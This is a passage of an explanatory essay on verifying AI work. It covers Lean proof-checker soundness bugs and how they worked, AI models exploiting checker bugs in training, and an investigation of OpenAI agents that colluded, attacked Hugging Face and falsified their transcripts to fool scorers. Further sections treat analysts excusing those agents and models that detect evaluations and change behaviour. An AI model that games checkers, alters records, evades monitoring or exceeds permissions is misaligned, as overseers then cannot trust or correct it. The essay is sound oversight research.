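Lean's release notice (2026) acknowledges that using comparator didn't protect people from the bug unless they also had an up-to-date nanoda. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the disproof used nanoda's newly reported bug, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

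### More bugs

AI had already helped to find other kernel bugs. In March 2026, a search with Claude's help found seven in Rocq's kernel. Three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notice (2026), the bug did not affect people who used comparator.

After the disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, which led to six fixes. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), only one of the six fixes is for a known soundness bug that could get past comparator.

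Selsam later reported three more ways to prove False. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), released on 21 August, describe how each one worked:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained those results together, so its answer could depend on the order of earlier comparisons.
- When the kernel could not work out whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a safeguard.
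- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, counts how many references to each object exist. Forcing that counter to overflow corrupted the kernel's memory.

De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, on 24 August. The independent checkers had mixed results. The table covers the Collatz bug, the soundness bug from Selsam's first search that could get past comparator, and Selsam's three later bugs:

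| Bug in the official kernel or runtime | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked type information (Collatz) | Not the same bug, but the old version had another | Same bug |
| Failure to spot disguised forms of the type of propositions (first search) | Caught the bug | Not reported |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Failure to recognise propositions | Accepted the bad proof | Probably unaffected |
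| Counter overflow | Unaffected | Not reported |

Only deliberately constructed input could trigger Selsam's three later bugs. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), the bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who only compile their own code. A company that accepts proofs from an AI system under pressure to produce them therefore had more reason to worry than a mathematician checking their own work.

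### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers two days after the Collatz fix. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing full proof terms for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

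De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs found with OpenAI's help. That claim covers only the first group of bugs. Nanoda later accepted the bad proof that exploited the kernel's failure to recognise propositions.

Nanoda's successes show that a second checker can catch bad proofs that the official kernel accepts. They do not fully answer Paulson, because people found the bugs behind those proofs by looking for them, and Nanoda did not stop a false theorem that someone was about to rely on. Still, it would have stopped several attacks if anyone had tried them, and it takes few resources to run on a proof of ordinary size. The evidence favours using a second checker, but not treating a proof as almost certainly correct because both checkers accept it.

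Paulson's other argument has held up better. In Isabelle and related systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. Developers build data types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work can't produce a contradiction. Lean puts more of this machinery in the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in its code for data types. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. For the strongest assurance, Paulson recommends Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose kernel comes with a correctness proof. Kumar co-wrote Candle and used the Collatz disproof when launching a company built on Candle.

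### Whether AI systems exploit bugs unasked

De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI systems in training sometimes try to exploit bugs in proof checkers. But Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone explicitly asked it to. Breitner has seen only publicity stunts made to look like unprompted attempts.

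An earlier case supports de Moura. Rute (May 2025) discussed a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had learned to exploit a bug in Lean's front end, the part that processes source code. When a proof combined a certain search command with a type mismatch, Lean 4.9.0 did not report that a step was missing and did not send the proof to the kernel. At least three of the model's published proofs depended on this bug, which newer versions of Lean had already fixed.

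Both views can be right. Training rewards whatever passes the check, so a model can learn to use a bug without planning to deceive, while Breitner is talking about agents that set out to cheat. In either case, the overseer gets an invalid proof that the checker appears to accept.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet, made in September 2026, in which Max predicts that within a year a flawed AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max's reason is that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or whether some turned up when a model cheated in training.

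Thomas, who writes Lean tools, bets against it. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will notice. A false proof that exploits a kernel bug must arrive as plain data, which people can examine in many ways without running the attacker's code. For example, if someone writes out the Collatz disproof's faulty data type as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the type reaches the kernel. Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside an enormous proof would be much harder to find. That is the main weakness in the argument, because AI systems already produce proofs tens of millions of lines long.

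### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner began looking for a better defence on 30 July. The idea was a checker that would use a simpler logic, based on set theory, to justify each of its steps. Claude wrote it as a modified version of nanoda. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but justifying every step made it too slow for practical use.

The alternative to justifying each run was to prove once that the checker is correct. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura announced it on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

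"Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type stands for a set, and each term of that type stands for a member of the set. A theorem is a type, and its proof is a term of that type. False stands for the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The consistency theorem rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm that would let a false statement through, including the kind behind the Collatz disproof.

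It does not cover the compiler that translates con-leche into machine code, or the runtime. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes had Claude test a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the library's verified code but one in Lean's runtime. In September, Ilunga (2026) used another runtime bug, not a kernel bug, to make Lean's editor mark a nonsensical proof as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*).

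Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result is called con-ron. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The two checkers depend on different things:

| What must be right | Con-leche | Con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| The consistency of the set theory | Yes | Yes |
| The meaning of the formal consistency theorem | Yes | Yes |
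| The official kernel's verdict on the correctness proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Lean's compiler and runtime, when checking a new proof | Yes | No |
| Rust's compiler and runtime, when checking a new proof | No | Yes |
| Aeneas's account of the Rust code | No | Yes |

Using both protects against a bug in either compiler or runtime, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both. It doesn't protect against a mistake they share, such as a consistency theorem that means less than people think. Mathematicians have little reason to doubt the set theory, and Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

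#### Whether the circle is harmful

Con-leche exists because people no longer fully trusted the official kernel, yet the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) raises this kind of objection to all computer-checked mathematics, arguing that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, and even the part of the AI model that handles text. The kernel, compiler and operating system are real dependencies, but the AI model is not, because a checker is useful for letting people accept a proof without trusting its author.

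But the circle does much less harm than it seems to. If the official kernel has an undiscovered bug, con-leche's proof is invalid only if it uses that bug, which an honestly written proof is unlikely to do by accident. With con-leche, users no longer need the official kernel to reject every bad proof that anyone might submit. They need it only to have been right about one fixed set of public proofs, which other checkers can recheck and people can study for years.

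The remaining danger is that the proof is dishonest. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, so it could in principle have put a flaw in the checker and used a kernel bug to conceal it, much as Thompson's compiler concealed its own alteration. Running the proof through con-leche would not rule this out, because a corrupted checker could accept its own proof. Nanoda is a better test because it has a different author and does not use Lean's runtime. Breitner's supervision also helps, though a person can miss things in a long proof.

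Lean now comes with the new checkers nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs a proof through all its checkers. De Moura expects the proof of lean4lean to be finished within months. Because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, finishing the proof would also test the kernel's design.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Breitner recounts that the Lean community turned to con-leche as it rushed to check the proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

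Claude had therefore written both the proof and one of the main tools for checking it. Con-leche applies fixed rules, so its result does not depend on who wrote the proof. The shared authorship would be a serious reason for doubt if con-leche were a language model, because models tend to judge their own work leniently. Even if Claude had written the proof to exploit a hidden flaw in con-leche, the proof would still have had to pass the official kernel and the other checkers, which Claude did not write.

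The statement was also much easier to examine than that of the classification of finite simple groups. The claim was that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a known list of exceptions, has real part one half. The zeta function is a standard object, and mathematicians had defined it in Mathlib long before an AI system could prove anything so difficult. A reader could therefore check what Claude had proved without reading the proof's 17 million lines.

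Proofs may soon become too large for this kind of checking. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size, so Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. Until they succeed, the largest AI-written proofs, where an exploit would be hardest to find, will also be the hardest to check with more than one kernel.

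## An investigation: auditing AI agents with AI analysts

Records of what AI agents have done can also grow too long for people to check, and there is no kernel to check them instead. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to fool the program they expected to score their work.

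In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe their attempt to establish what happened. Their work formed a verification chain in which the public, as overseer, relied on the investigators, the investigators relied on AI analysts, and the analysts relied on records that the agents under study could partly alter.

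### More text than three people could read

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the length of the transcripts at about 10,000 novels. Reading a novel a day each, the three investigators could have read the equivalent of 18 novels in their six days on site, or less than 0.2% of the transcripts.

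Reading a sample of the messages would have been of limited help, because most made little sense without their context. For example, the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of some project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the other agents' work.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A typical search had four steps.

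1. The investigators described a behaviour to look for, such as an agent trying to warn a human.
2. Sol went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.
4. The investigators read the write-up and checked some passages by hand.

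Anything Sol overlooked in the second step was unlikely to reach a person. The analysts' write-ups also ran to well over a thousand pages, too many to check fully, and the investigators had no time to read much of the output from some searches.

### How the analysts failed

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution about the analysts, and the first is uncaught errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries found them in 96 transcripts but missed several more cases, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

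The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and given it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analyst review the case, which made the account less accurate. The second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". This was the message board, where other agents were taking part in the same attack.

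A charitable reading can still be right. Another agent had considered an option that it called less suspicious, and an analyst argued that the agent was worried about an automated filter, not a person. That is plausible, but the analyst's opinion is weak evidence because it habitually excuses the agents.

Finally, the investigators had no protection against an analyst that set out to deceive them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The rest were an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues note that Sol had cooperated in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about such cooperation might have made it more likely to collude. They did not notice it lying, but aren't confident that they would have. An analyst from another developer would have had less in common with the agents, though models from different developers also share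 errors.

The investigators nevertheless judged that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. Albergotti argues that the attempt to use AI against AI fell short, and reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". The AI analysis did fall short of a careful human reading, but three people with six days could not realistically have read more than a small fraction of the transcripts themselves.

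### Which findings depend most on the analysts

If an analyst reports that an agent wrote a particular sentence, a person can look it up, so quotations work rather like certificates. The evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task consists largely of quotations.

Readers cannot check a finding that something rarely happened by looking up a passage, so its reliability depends on how much the analysts missed. The searches found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. They also found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The finding about alerting humans is more credible, because an analyst that sympathised with the agents would have no obvious reason to overlook their good behaviour but could easily overlook or excuse concealment.

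The investigators could test some of the analysts' work against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the analysts helped build a method for estimating the times. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times from the method, one by one, and found a median error of about 12 seconds. They also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI. An overseer could similarly test a search for deception by planting known examples in the transcripts.

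A single investigation can show that these failures occur, even with a leading model and careful investigators, but not how often, because we only know about the errors that someone caught. It also doesn't show why the analysts were lenient. They may have favoured a related model, or they may have absorbed the outlook of whatever they read. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same transcripts to unrelated models and to people. The investigators say better prompts reduced some of the problems, so the results may also depend on how they used Sol.

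### Records that the agents could alter

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, though fully successful falsification might have left no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages first, and that some of those attempts would have been visible. This is a good argument, but it relies partly on the same analysts to notice those attempts. Reassuringly, the agents also often described their alterations in their reasoning traces, and a search found no evidence that they had tried to manipulate those traces.

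The agents falsified entries because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and look for cheating, although OpenAI wasn't using one. That expectation alone gave them a reason to corrupt the evidence a verifier would use, so an overseer who relies on transcripts needs to keep them where the agents can't alter them.

The message board had a similar weakness to DigiNotar's logs. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy, but they can't rule it out.

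Missing records were a bigger problem at first. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they picked random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They traced only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript in their set. OpenAI's more detailed search found six, so the analysts had missed half the matches. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

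OpenAI then supplied every transcript from the benchmark runs that matched a simple search for use of the main board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. The test is convincing because it compares two separate records and doesn't rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts are complete. It could not detect agents that communicated only outside the board, although the investigators found little sign of important activity there.

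The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If the work had stopped there, the investigators would have relied on a selected minority of the evidence without knowing that agents had falsified some of it. CrossCert's incomplete list had left its auditor in a similar position.

### What OpenAI controlled

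OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

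Such limits can mislead readers even if every answer is correct. At OpenAI's request, the investigators considered whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They concluded that it had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But readers may blame the benchmark too much, because the investigators weren't free to give a matching account of the training.

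OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The published version opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from an unexplained gap, but they have to trust the investigators that it is true.

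The investigators accepted no payment apart from the credits, but METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The pollution auditors in Gujarat faced stronger pressure of this kind. But the investigators published the weaknesses of their own methods in detail, which auditors who mainly wanted to please a client would have little reason to do.

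### Evaluators inside AI companies

Both companies have since announced longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says that the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

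OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | OpenAI investigation, August | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three people from METR and Redwood | Six METR staff, and other evaluators with less access | Four organisations |
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Employee-like access for METR | A scope agreed with each organisation |
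| Company's power over publication | Can redact any non-public information | No veto over METR, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation broader access, while OpenAI's brings in more organisations. Broad access makes it harder for the company to steer evaluators away from a problem. Several organisations are less likely to share one team's blind spots or its loyalty to the company, but this helps only if they check enough of the same things.

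Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's access depends on the company's agreement. Neither arrangement includes the random assignment and central payment used in Gujarat.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an early result that shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but this did not prevent METR from publishing the disagreement.

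The same project included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly seven times the labour that the investigators spent on site at OpenAI. Yet METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Better access therefore gave METR firmer grounds for its conclusions, but the public could check little more than before and needed nearly as much referral trust.

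### When a system suspects a test

Evaluators with good access still have to decide how far a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. If the model can recognise tests, their verdict may apply only to how it acts when it detects one. This is a failure of binding. A cryptographic hash could prove that the company released exactly the model the evaluators tested, but not that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

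The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

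The 96% figure does not show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. To see how much such a change could matter, suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave on 0.2% of tests. If it suspects a test on 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave on 4.5% of real tasks, more than 20 times as often. But if it also suspects a test on 96% of real tasks, the evaluators' figure will be accurate. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and what it does when it suspects one.

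A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. An evaluator who discarded every transcript that mentioned a test would therefore miss nearly all the transcripts in which the model recognized one.

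In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Reducing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, and increasing it made such behaviour less common. Good results in ordinary tests may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, this awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

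Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise with real internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model says it suspects a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.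 Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. Repeating the tests won't show which is right if the models recognise the new tests too.

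Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with cases where it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. With that access, they could suppress the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes, though the intervention might also affect the model in other ways.

Developers can also watch what models do outside tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. A model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested during real work, but the records of that work are far too long for people to read without AI analysts.
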